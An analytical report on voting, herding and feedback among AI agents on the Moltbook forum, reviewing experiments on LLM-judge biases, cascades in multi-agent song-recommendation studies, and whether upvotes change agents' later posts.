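Irregular timing is weaker evidence of human authorship than it may appear. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting, with median gaps of under four minutes, and interpreted it as a sign of automated scripts working in bursts. Moltbook also shortened the interval between visits from about four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, during the period Li studied, and a 44-hour outage a few days earlier had interrupted all agents' schedules. Both events could make a fully automated agent look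 irregular. Still, a religion that opened by announcing "63 Prophet seats" does sound like a joke written by a person.

Votes on a post written by a person can still show what agents approve of, as long as agents cast them. But people can also arrange votes. Li found 118 identical posts with the slogan "Karma for Karma", and one of the best-connected agents listed in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) is described in its profile as "speedrunning Moltbook karma".

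Some votes also follow a fixed rule that has little to do with approval. Spinner and Illingworth's bot summarized the day's themes and then upvoted every post it cited. According to Astral Codex Ten, an agent called Eudaemon campaigned against automatic upvoting by other agents. The blog's author could see only one or two upvotes on each post, though, and wondered whether Eudaemon was hallucinating the problem.

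### What models prefer in experiments

Experiments avoid most of these problems, because researchers choose the texts and know which model is judging them. In *AI–AI bias* (PNAS, 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose between two consumer products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open-weight models all tended to choose the option that a model had described. A small group of human raters showed a weaker preference for the model's descriptions, which suggests that better writing does not explain the whole effect.

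Models write most of the text on Moltbook, so a general preference for model-written text would do little to distinguish one post from another. An agent's preference for text like its own would have more effect. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that models give higher ratings to text whose wording they find more predictable, whether or not they wrote it. If voters on Moltbook share this bias, it would favour the style of whichever model is most common there, which may be Claude. Only 1.5% of the agents in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data name their model in their profile, but 89% of those name Claude.

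Other experiments test models as judges of chatbot answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took answers containing a list and padded them with a reworded copy of it. GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in only 9%. The models also seemed to favour their own answers, though the data were too limited to establish this. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that judges, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty.

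These results come from models that are two or more generations old, and GPT-4's much better performance on the padding test suggests that the bias towards length may shrink as models improve. The task is also different, since a judge has to pick the better of two answers, whereas an agent on Moltbook reads a page of unrelated posts and can leave without voting. The experiments are evidence of what a model is likely to favour if it votes, but they don't show how often it will vote.

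### Can an agent's choices be predicted?

If agents have individual tastes, their past behaviour should help predict what they choose next. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, from June 2026, tests this with nine recommendation methods. Each method learned from nine weeks of Moltbook activity, then predicted which new communities an agent would post or comment in during the tenth week. Because the test covers posting and commenting, it is only indirect evidence about votes.

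Recommending the most popular communities to every agent worked about as well as any other method. On average, ten such recommendations included 2.3% of the new communities an agent went on to join. Recommendations based on which communities tend to share members scored highest on this measure, at 2.4%, but the difference is well within chance. Recommendations based on a separate taste profile learned for each agent scored only 1.5%, and those based only on agents' descriptions of themselves scored 0.1%.

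Most agents had joined very few communities, but sparse data doesn't seem to explain this result, because the taste profiles did no better for agents with long histories. Among agents with at least 100 recorded posts and comments, the profiles identified 0.2% of the new communities, compared with 0.8% for the method based on shared members.

Recommending the most popular communities predicted 2.3% of agents' choices, but 5.3% when the researchers weighted each community by the karma its posts had received. Agents may be drawn to communities where posts win approval, or karma may only help the algorithm discount communities full of spam.

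Individual tastes may be weak because many agents run on the same few models and share their biases. Even a weak preference can have a consistent effect on selection if thousands of agents share it. The experiment can't establish that agents share preferences, because the platform's defaults might also lead them to the same communities. Even the best predictions missed about 94% of agents' choices, so agents may have tastes that these methods failed to detect.

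### Traits that agents seem to reward

The trait with the most evidence from Moltbook itself is writing about life as an AI agent. Li found that posts following the skill file's suggestions, such as reflecting on AI life or describing how the agent had helped its human, made up only 3% of posts but averaged 73 upvotes, compared with 18 for the rest. Both groups averaged almost the same number of comments. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* analysed 357 science-related posts from late February and found that reflections on agents' consciousness, existence and ethics were well received, while posts about human culture got less attention. In Moltbook's first days, the top post in the humour community was a joke about "the duality of being an AI agent", with 549 upvotes, according to *a short list of moltbook shitposts*.

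These sources agree, but all three cover the site's first month, and each has a weakness. Posts about "my human" were more than twice as common before the outage as after it, so part of the difference Li reports may come from inflated scores at launch. Many of the posts about human culture in the science sample advertised a single website, which is reason enough to ignore them. The skill file also recommends some of these topics, so agents may be upvoting what they were told to write about. I consider the support moderate for early Moltbook and weak for agents in general.

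Posts by authors with high karma get more upvotes, a pattern well established by data from more than 1.5 million posts. It is much less clear whether agents upvote these posts *because* of the author's reputation. Answering that requires an experiment in which agents see the same post with different karma scores for its author.

Experiments provide good evidence that models prefer text that reads like their own, but nobody has shown that this preference affects votes on the forum. One test would be to check whether agents running on Claude upvote other Claude agents more often than expected by chance, which requires knowing which model each agent uses.

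The evidence on length is mixed. Some older judges clearly favoured longer answers, and long posts on Moltbook are more likely to get a response, but the number of upvotes hardly rises with length. Agents may favour a full post over a very short one without rewarding further length.

The evidence that agents upvote a confident tone is the weakest. It consists of judges' lower scores for hedged answers and SelfOrigin's post, whose score was probably forged. ChatBotKit's agent found essays about their authors' unreliability at the top of its feed, which is nearly the opposite. But an essay can describe its author's uncertainty in a very confident tone, and a judge that penalizes "I'm not sure" in a factual answer might still rate it highly.

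## Do early votes snowball among AI agents?

An agent that fetches a post from Moltbook receives the post's score along with its text. If a high score makes agents more likely to upvote, early votes lead to more votes, and two equally appealing posts can end up with very different totals. Field data alone can't show whether this happens, because an appealing post would keep collecting votes even if agents ignored its score.

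*Herding* means choosing an option because others have chosen it, and not only on one's own judgement of it. A *cascade* is herding in which each choice prompts more of the same, so that early choices largely determine the collective result. Herding can be sensible. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city who picks the busy restaurant, assuming the crowd knows more. This justification is weaker for AI agents, because many of them run on the same few models. If two agents would have judged a post alike anyway, one learns very little from the other's upvote.

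### Experiments with people

Researchers can separate herding from quality by running the same competition several times or by adding fake votes at random. Social scientists did both with people long before Moltbook existed.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, so a song that succeeded purely on merit should have done about equally well in all eight worlds.

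Downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds where participants saw download counts than among participants who saw none, and the same song could be a hit in one world and a flop in another. The best songs seldom failed and the worst seldom succeeded, but the others could do well or badly. These results come from two experiments, one that showed the songs in a randomly ordered grid and one that showed them in a single list with the most downloaded song at the top. Success was more unequal and less predictable with the sorted list.

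In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a live news site similar to Reddit. They manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. A single fake upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment. It also raised the comment's final score by 25% on average, according to Taylor's (2013) own summary of the study, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. A fake downvote had no lasting effect on average, because some readers followed it while others upvoted the comment to correct it.

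Since downvotes are so rare on Moltbook, almost all voting there is of the kind that people followed without correcting.

### The song experiment with 13 models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeated the fake-vote experiment with language-model agents in *OASIS*, a simulator of social media sites, and reported that the agents herded more than people. A much larger test followed in October 2026, when *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues) adapted the song experiment for 168,480 agents running on 13 models.

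The researchers generated 48 new songs, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training, and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It first saw all 48 titles and had to pick exactly four. It then read the lyrics of those four songs and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent took its turn.

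Each model had 17 separate worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order without counts, so the result shows how much each song appeals to that model without influence from other agents. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each. In the eight weak-influence worlds, agents saw the current counts, with the titles still in random order. In the eight strong-influence worlds, the titles were also sorted from most to least recommended, and the prompt mentioned this order.

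The weak-influence condition is like reading Moltbook's newest posts with their scores shown, and the strong-influence condition is like reading its top feed. But the agents in this experiment always saw all 48 titles. An agent that fetches only a forum's top 15 posts never sees the rest, so sorting by score may well matter more on a forum than it did here.

### How far the worlds drifted

A song's market share, p(i), is its fraction of all recommendations in a world. Hashemi and colleagues use KL divergence, as in the RLHF penalty, to measure how far a world moved from the model's independent judgement. D is the KL divergence of a world's 48 market shares from those in the independent world. They first add half a recommendation to every count, because a song that no agent recommended in the independent world could otherwise make D infinite.

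Under strong influence, D averaged 1.19 across the 13 models. Recommendations that were at first spread evenly over all 48 songs would produce the same figure if they narrowed to an even spread over about 15.

All 13 models diverged from their independent judgement under both kinds of influence. On average, they diverged about nine times as much as the people in the 2006 experiments did under weak influence, and about four times as much under strong influence. The gap is smaller under strong influence because sorting the list affected people more. It raised the models' average divergence by about 65%, while the human average must have more than tripled.

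The other main measure, unpredictability, compares the influence worlds with one another. For each song, it takes every possible pair of the eight worlds, 28 in all, and averages the difference in market share:

u(i) = (1/28) · Σ |pⱼ(i) − pₖ(i)|

U is the average of u(i) over the 48 songs. It was 0.0239 under strong influence, compared with 0.0028 between random halves of the independent world. Both numbers are small because the average song's share is only 0.021. A U of 0.0239 means that about 57% of the recommendations in one strong-influence world would have to go to other songs to match another world with the same model and songs. Without counts, the figure is about 7%.

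Models that reason before they answer herded less. Under strong influence, the eight models without reasoning diverged about three times as far as the five with it, and were more than twice as unpredictable as people. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence, but not under weak influence. Divergence also fell as models' scores on a general capability index rose, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak. So agents running on newer models probably herd less on a task like this one. But the correlation is across only 13 models, and the more capable ones differ from the others in many ways besides capability.

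### The first thirty agents

Hashemi and colleagues also checked how well the choices of the first 30 agents in a world predicted those of all later agents. The table compares this with how well the songs' independent appeal predicted their shares. All figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Independent appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Independent appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
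|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.673 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

The effect was most extreme with Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. When the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices almost completely determined the final ranking, which had little to do with the songs the model liked on its own. GPT-5's early choices mostly matched the songs it liked independently, so it mattered less that later agents followed them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which belongs to what is probably the most common model family on Moltbook, fell in between. Its agents' independent preferences still showed in the final ranking, but the first 30 choices predicted that ranking better, even when the titles were in random order.

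People behaved differently when the list was unsorted. Their early choices said little about the final result, which followed the songs' appeal.

Human cascades also tended to correct themselves. The researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the models, some worlds moved closer and others moved away, and the average change under strong influence was near zero. This lack of consistent correction is more worrying for Gemma 3 4B, whose popular songs were largely arbitrary, than for GPT-5, whose rankings had less to correct. The experiment can't rule out that the models' cascades would have corrected themselves after more than 720 agents.

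### How much the song experiment can show

The multiples of nine and four are rough because people and models did different tasks. People listened to music, chose how many songs to try, and downloaded the ones they wanted to keep. The models read lyrics, always picked four, and made recommendations. Nobody has yet run the new version with human participants.

People also strongly favored items near the top of the list, even when the order was random, while most of the models picked about evenly from all positions. Some of the human response to a sorted list was therefore to position rather than popularity, so Hashemi and colleagues think their comparison is more likely to understate the difference between models and people than to exaggerate it.

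The comparison between worlds with and without counts is much stronger evidence. For each of the 13 models, the songs and the way of generating personas were the same in both, and displaying the counts was enough to change the result. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, did not weaken the effect. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced the average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75. This suggests that the agents relied on the counts partly because they had to narrow down 48 songs by title alone.

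Each world also contained only one model, while Moltbook has a mixture. No one has tested whether agents on different models would counteract one another's habits or all follow the same counts.

The models may also have recognized the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations with language-model agents, gave six recent models the instructions from these studies and asked them to infer the purpose, which they did correctly 65% of the time. The original song experiment is famous, so a model shown download-style counts beside unknown songs may produce the herding described in its training data. The audit mainly examines whether simulations are good evidence about people, which matters less when agents are the subject. But a model that reproduces a well-known result in an experiment may not behave the same way on a forum.

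### When every reader upvotes

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) appears to contradict these findings. The researchers turned 30 classic social experiments into simulations and tested whether eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, reproduced the direction of the human result. (The cascade in the title is a build-up of errors in a simulation.) In one simulation, based on the fake-vote experiment, twelve agents read a comment about longer library hours during exams, one after another, and each could upvote it, downvote it or abstain. The comment started with a score of 0, +1 or −1.

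In the run that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, all 12 readers upvoted the comment in all three cases. The final scores of 12, 13 and 11 differed only by the fake vote. Across eight models with five runs each, an initial upvote made no difference in about 30 of the 40 runs. The rest were split evenly between more upvotes and fewer.

This doesn't show that the models ignore scores. If every reader already upvotes a comment that starts at zero, an extra initial upvote can't make them more likely to. Suppose that seeing a higher score raises an undecided reader's chance of upvoting from 50% to 73%. Among 12 such readers, that adds almost three votes. For readers who were already 99% likely to upvote, the same increase in log-odds raises the chance to only 99.6%, which adds less than a tenth of a vote among 12 readers, too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

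Other results in the same study support this explanation. In a simulation where agents made repeated numerical estimates, with or without seeing other agents' estimates, all 40 runs showed an effect in the same direction as the human experiment. So the same models respond to one another when their answers have room to change.

The study also includes a version of the song experiment. Visible counts had the expected effect in half of the runs and the opposite effect in the other half. The experiment used only eight agents over eight rounds, which leaves little time for a cascade to build, and the scoring counted even a tiny difference as an effect in one direction or the other. I would give this result much less weight than the one from worlds of 720 agents.

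The library comment is still a useful warning. If agents upvote everything they read, a post's score is just the number of agents that saw it, and an early lead can still grow if the feed shows high-scoring posts to more agents. Moltbook agents as a whole are far from upvoting everything, since so many posts there get no upvotes at all. Some individual agents may come close, such as those instructed to upvote every post they cite.

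### Likes on a simulated Weibo

*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a choice more like the one on a forum. It simulated a day on the Chinese platform Weibo with 558 agents, all running on a small Qwen model, starting from 50 real posts about the AI company DeepSeek. At each visit an agent saw between about 7 and 33 posts with their likes and reshares, and it could like, repost, quote or just read. Reading made up 73% to 98% of all actions, which left plenty of room for popularity to affect how often agents did more than read.

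Agents reacted far more often to posts that were already popular. In the condition with the smallest feed and no description of what other users usually do, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a post's earlier engagement multiplied the odds of a reaction by about 102. In the fitted model, a post with no earlier engagement had about a 6% chance of a reaction, while a post one unit higher had an 86% chance. With the largest feed, the multiplier fell to about 45.

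These figures are probably much larger than the effect of popularity itself. The counts came from the agents' own earlier choices, and all the agents shared one underlying model. A post that this model tends to choose will attract reactions early and late, even if every agent ignores the counts. The experiment had no version with hidden or randomly assigned counts, which could have separated the effect of popularity from the agents' shared tendencies.

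Peng and colleagues did control another kind of social information, the prompt's description of what users typically do. Reposts rose from less than 2% of the agents' reactions without a description to between 62% and 83% when the prompt described reposting as the norm. Agents thus readily adopt a behaviour when told it is common, although they may partly just be following the prompt. Researchers who study cultural evolution class such copying of majorities as one of several transmission biases.

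### A reward for being early

This report's earlier comparison of votes and RLHF assumed that each style of post has a fixed level of approval. Under herding, approval also depends on how many votes a post already has, and therefore on chance and timing.

A standard model from probability theory, the Pólya urn, shows how much early votes can matter. Suppose two posts are equally appealing and each starts with one vote. Each new voter picks a post with probability proportional to its current votes. The first new vote raises the expected final share of the post that receives it from one half to two thirds. After a thousand votes, one more changes the expected share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The final split is equally likely to fall anywhere between nearly all votes for one post and nearly all for the other. If voters ignored the counts, the split would settle close to half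 and half.

Feed ranking can add to the advantage. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the Reddit formula that Yang and colleagues use in their simulator comes to

h = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + t / 45,000

apart from a constant, where t is the time of posting in seconds. Going from 1 vote to 10 lifts a post as much as going from 10 to 100, and either is worth as much as being 12.5 hours newer. Moltbook's hot ranking may use a different formula. But any ranking that works this way gives the first few votes a large influence on who sees the post next, even if agents pay no attention to the score itself.

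Such a signal partly rewards whatever brings in early votes, which could be an appealing opening line but also a large following, a post at a quiet hour, or an owner with extra accounts that can vote. The song experiment gives a rough idea of how much appeal matters. Under strong influence, independent appeal accounted for about half of the variation in songs' market shares among reasoning models, and only about a tenth among other models.

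It is not known how much early votes snowball on Moltbook. The very unequal distribution of karma isn't good evidence of cascades, because forged votes, differences in activity and shared taste would also produce it. In the song experiment, the models' recommendations were already much more unequal than people's downloads before any agent saw a count. Most Moltbook posts also receive too few votes for a long cascade, so any snowballing is probably concentrated in the few posts that reach the top of the feed. A direct test would give randomly chosen new posts one extra upvote and track their scores.

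Even a strong cascade doesn't necessarily favour one style of writing. If posts win by luck, confessional essays should benefit about as often as coding tips, and over thousands of posts the more appealing style would still come out ahead. The luck averages out much less if agents imitate the few winning posts. Agents could then model hundreds of posts on an essay that got ahead by chance, and its style would spread even though they had no particular preference for it.

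## Do agents change what they write after being upvoted?

Two research teams studied data from Moltbook's first weeks and reached opposite conclusions about whether upvotes change what agents post. One team compared agents' posts before and after their most upvoted post, and concluded that agents post more after a success and drift away from their stated personas. The other team checked whether agents' new posts resembled their earlier high-scoring posts more than their low-scoring ones, and found no sign that the scores influenced what agents wrote.

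If the scores do matter, votes shape the forum through each agent's response to its own success as well as through ranked feeds.

### Posting more after a success

The team that reported drift looked at about 45,000 agents with positive karma and calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. They interpreted a share above 50% as a sign that the agent had become more active. The average share was around 60% for the agents with the most karma and fell steadily to around 35% for those with karma just above five. At lower karma levels, it fluctuated too much to show a trend.

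By the team's own standard, then, many agents posted less after their success. But 50% is the wrong standard for an agent with few posts. Suppose votes have no effect, so that the top post is equally likely to be any of an agent's n posts. The average share of posts that come after it is then

(n − 1) / 2n

because the top post counts towards the total but can't come after itself. This gives 0% for an agent with one post, 25% for two, 33% for three and 45% for ten. An average of 35% is about what chance would produce among agents with three or four posts each, so it is evidence neither for nor against an effect.

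The 60% figure for the agents with the most karma is harder to explain this way, since the formula never reaches 50%. It means these agents tended to have their best post fairly early. Encouragement could cause that, but so could the inflated scores of the launch period. Karma in this sample reaches about 14.6 million, which would take nearly 100 upvotes from each of the 148,000 agents in the team's data. An agent whose best post came in the first days also had most of the month left to post. And more frequent visits from 5 February gave every agent more chances to post, whether or not anyone had upvoted it.

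### Drift away from the persona

To measure content, the same team used *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* compares two of these lists and is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. The team calculated the similarity between an agent's profile description and each of its posts, then averaged it separately over the posts before and after the most upvoted one.

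The sample was 9,214 agents with a usable description and at least three posts. Similarity fell for 71% of them, and the mean fell by about a quarter, from 0.345 to 0.256. Agents whose best post had a higher score were more likely to drift. The team concluded that stronger social rewards cause stronger drift.

The comparison has no control, however. Posts after the peak are less like the description than posts before it, but any two periods in an agent's history might differ in this way. The same team reports that agents' posts become less like their descriptions as the agents interact more, so a decline after almost any date is likely. A proper control would pick a random post from each agent's history, treat it as the peak, and repeat the calculation. If about 71% of agents still drifted, the upvotes would not explain the drift.

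Self-introductions could account for part of the decline. Newcomers to a forum often begin by saying who they are, and an introduction repeats much of what the profile says. Take an invented agent whose first post is an introduction with a similarity of 0.55 to its description, and whose other posts all score 0.26. If its most upvoted post is its fourth, the average before the peak is

(0.55 + 0.26 + 0.26) / 3 ≈ 0.36

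and the average afterwards is 0.26. This agent never changed how it writes, yet its similarity fell by 27%, slightly more than the average in the data. The effect is larger for an agent that peaks with its second post, because the introduction is then the only post in the "before" group. High scores were concentrated in the launch period, when most agents were new, so introductions might also explain why agents with higher scores appeared to drift more. Nobody has repeated the analysis without first posts, which would be easy to do.

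The forum was also changing. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) found that 58% of the posts in its sample from the first twelve days were automated commands for minting tokens. On 11 and 12 February, Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a surge to 148,897 new posts a day, while comments fell below 10,000. An agent that switched from chatting to minting tokens would count as having drifted, even if its owner had just found a new use for the account.

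A long-running agent's manner can also drift without votes or any other approval or disapproval. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organizations in long coding sessions and found that many lost their usual assistant persona. Some changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Summarizing the older part of the session did not reliably restore the persona. The test used probing questions, so its results aren't directly comparable with similarity scores from a forum.

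Distance from the persona also measures agents' response to votes only indirectly. An agent that learned from its most popular post should write more posts like it. If that post matched its persona perfectly, learning from the votes would bring the agent's writing closer to the persona description.

### Comparing real scores with shuffled ones

The other team measured movement towards popular posts directly and included a control. It divided each agent's posts into consecutive windows of, for example, ten posts. In each window it identified the 30% of posts with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest, then tested whether the next window was closer to the high-scoring posts and further from the low-scoring ones.

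Let c_top and c_bot be the average embeddings of the high- and low-scoring posts, c_curr the average of the whole current window, and c_next the average of the next one. Distance is one minus cosine similarity. The team defined

Δ_top = dist(c_next, c_top) − dist(c_curr, c_top)

Δ_bot = dist(c_next, c_bot) − dist(c_curr, c_bot)

Net Progress = Δ_bot − Δ_top

An agent that moves towards its successes has a negative Δ_top, and one that moves away from its failures has a positive Δ_bot. Both make Net Progress positive.

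Suppose an agent writes five confessional essays and five coding tips, and the three top posts are all essays while the three bottom posts are all tips. Assume for simplicity that all posts of one kind have the same embedding, and that essays and tips have a cosine similarity of zero. If the agent's next ten posts are eight essays and two tips, the distances are as follows.

| Window | Distance to high-scoring posts | Distance to low-scoring posts |
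|---|---|---|
| Current (5 essays, 5 tips) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Next (8 essays, 2 tips) | 0.03 | 0.76 |

Net Progress is (0.76 − 0.29) − (0.03 − 0.29) = 0.73. Net Progress would have been zero if the agent had stayed at five of each, and −0.73 if it had moved to eight tips.

For the control, the team shuffled the scores within each window and recalculated. In our example, a shuffle puts essays on top about as often as tips, so the agent's move towards essays counts as a move towards the higher-scoring type in some shuffles and away from it in others. If agents respond to votes, the real scores should give higher values than the shuffled ones.

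They did not. Net Progress was centred on zero, and its distribution almost matched that of the shuffled scores. The result held when the team replaced embeddings with counts of short word sequences, which are more sensitive to phrasing.

The team also tested whether agents pick up content from posts they comment on. It compared an agent's 20 posts before a comment with the 20 after it, and found that the agent's writing shifted no more toward that post than toward a random post from the same day. Commenting on a post therefore probably has no lasting effect on what an agent writes. The comparison doesn't rule out influence from the feed as a whole, because a shift toward everything posted that day would cancel out.

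### How far the null result goes

Shuffling controls for most of the explanations that undermine the drift result, because introductions, platform changes and general drift affect the real and shuffled calculations alike. The null result is therefore stronger evidence than the drift result on whether votes influence what agents write. But several features of the test would make a real response hard to detect.

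With windows of ten posts, the test includes only agents with at least 20 posts. The data end on 8 February and contain 290,251 posts by 38,830 authors, an average of about 7.5 each, so the test covers only unusually active agents. The same team found that the most active agents changed least over time. This is partly because averages over more posts are steadier, but heavy posters may also be more likely to run on a fixed script that votes can't influence.

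Embeddings may not capture changes in style. In the example, essays and tips had nothing in common. If the same agent wrote both in similar language, so that their cosine similarity were 0.9, the same move from five essays to eight would produce a Net Progress of only 0.06. The word-sequence version of the test reduces this problem, but it would still not detect some changes, such as a more confident tone expressed in different words.

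A bigger problem is that more than half of Moltbook posts have no upvotes, so in many windows most posts are tied and the "low-scoring" group is an arbitrary selection from the ties. An agent that responded only to its rare successes would contribute a few informative windows and many meaningless ones. Also, if only one agent in fifty adjusted to its scores, the overall distribution would look almost the same as if none did.

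There is also reason to expect a null result for this period, because agents can't adjust to scores they don't read. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the checklist that agents fetched from Moltbook's server had no step for looking at their own posts until about 1 March. The test therefore shows how agents behaved when their routine didn't direct them to check, and it would be worth repeating on data from later in the year.

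Even agents that checked might not have stayed long enough to learn much. Of the agents with at least five posts or comments in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 92.7% had stopped posting and commenting at least two days before collection ended. Agents also didn't seem to know what had been popular on the site. The team that shuffled the scores published 45 posts asking other agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen of these received comments, and only one drew recommendations of real accounts or posts.

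### When Moltbook changed the instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity in the week before and the week after each of six changes to Moltbook's instruction files (the period after the last change was only four days). They concluded that agents follow checklist items and fixed limits but ignore general advice.

| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
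| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on agents' first 24 hours | First-day activity of new agents fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Arithmetic puzzles; looser rules on following | Posts per day rose by 160% |
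| About 1 March | New checklist, with steps for upvoting and for answering replies | Posts per day fell by 48% |

The new rules probably don't fully explain some of these effects. New agents were limited to 20 comments on their first day, but their average fell from about 29 comments to 0.4. A limit of 20 can't produce a fall to almost zero, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the wave of accounts that posted in bulk and never commented. Posts promoting cryptocurrency fell by 83% in the main community after the ban, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. This implies that other posts fell by about 79% in the same week, so most of the drop in cryptocurrency promotion was part of a general decline.

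The March change is the most convincing case. The new checklist contained the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and the number of posts halved. Even here, no group of agents kept the old checklist, so the only comparison is between one week and the next.

The same checklist told agents to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy". The share of comments with an upvote rose by about a tenth, which was less than half a percentage point, and the share of posts with an upvote fell slightly. Zerhoudi and colleagues see the rise for comments as support for their conclusion, but the instruction covered posts too. It may have had little effect because agents were already upvoting what they enjoyed, or because they enjoyed very little.

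Another new instruction is more relevant to whether agents respond to approval. It made replying to activity on their own posts the top priority, which should have led agents to notice how others received their work. The share of discussions in which the author took part fell slightly, from 13.1% to 12.7%. Four days may have been too short for many agents to have a new discussion to return to, but this result gives no evidence that they suddenly became more interested in feedback.

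Agents kept some habits through all six changes, including their flattering tone and their use of similar vocabulary in every community. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these habits to the underlying models. This explanation is plausible and fits the null result on votes, since a habit that didn't change when the checklist was rewritten probably wouldn't change after a few upvotes.

### Persona files, models and memory

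*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* describes an experiment in which researchers ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week in spring 2026, varying one part of their configuration at a time. Each agent ran about 400 sessions. One used OpenClaw's default settings and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the other 12, four had different persona files, four had different models, and four had different operating rules, with either high or low autonomy and with or without memory. The researchers counted words per post or comment and how often agents used phrases of disagreement such as "however" or "I disagree".

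| What varied | Words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 11 |
| Persona file | 9 to 261 | 3 to 33 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 14 to 20 |
| Operating rules and memory | 66 to 93 | 5 to 7 |

Persona files unsurprisingly made by far the largest difference. The agent that averaged nine words had instructions to speak rarely, and the one that disagreed most had instructions to be a contrarian. The choice of model alone can also change an agent's style considerably. Under the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote more than twice as much as GPT-5.4.

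Memory had no consistent effect here, though one might expect it to matter if agents learned from how other agents received their posts. Among the high-autonomy agents, the one with memory wrote longer posts and visited more communities than the one without (eight versus five). Among the low-autonomy agents, the one with memory wrote shorter posts and visited fewer communities (four versus eleven).

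But there was only one agent per configuration, so nobody knows how much two identical agents would have differed. The researchers also did not vary votes, and they blocked agents from editing their own persona files. Blocking those edits was sensible for their purpose, but it removed one of the main ways approval could have had a lasting effect. Still, the experiment indicates that an owner can change an agent's style more with a quick edit to one file than votes have been shown to change it in a month.

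### A ranked feed in a controlled experiment

The best evidence that peer votes can affect what agents write comes from a simulated forum. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) ran 448 trials, fixing the design before they saw the results. In each trial, 12 agents with different personas, all running on the same model, spent six rounds discussing a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI-generated content. Six agents started in favour and six against, with varying strength.

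In each round, every agent wrote a post of up to 180 characters and updated its opinion, then liked, ignored or downvoted up to five posts by others. In the ranked-feed condition, agents saw five posts from the previous round, sorted by likes, before writing. In the control condition, they saw only the topic. The experiment's main question was whether four accounts pushing an argument persuade agents more than one account does when agents see the same number of posts either way. The remaining trials added hostile accounts to test this, but the results were inconclusive.

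Usman and Williamson measured how alike the 12 final posts were by calculating the cosine similarity of every pair. They represented each post using TF-IDF, which records the words a text contains and gives more weight to rarer ones. The ranked feed raised the average similarity by 0.0082 among four small models (95% interval 0.0043 to 0.0121) and by 0.0109 among three larger ones (0.0069 to 0.0151). The effect was positive for six of the seven models, and the average effect in each group was positive for all four topics.

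The effect is therefore fairly certain but very small. Twelve posts form 66 pairs, so an average increase of 0.0082 is equivalent to one pair going from sharing no words to being about half alike while the other 65 stay the same.

The feed's effect on opinions was less consistent. In each trial, Usman and Williamson designated one side of the debate and measured the share of agents starting on the opposite side that were still there at the end. Among the small models, the ranked feed lowered this share by 3.9 percentage points, or about one fewer agent every four trials. Most of the drop came from one model, Qwen 3.5 4B, which fell 12.5 points, while Gemma 4 E4B didn't change. Among the larger models, the average drop was 1.0 point, which chance could easily explain. So these trials don't show that ranked feeds generally reduce dissent among agents. They also don't test what happens to a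 small minority, since the two sides started equal in size.

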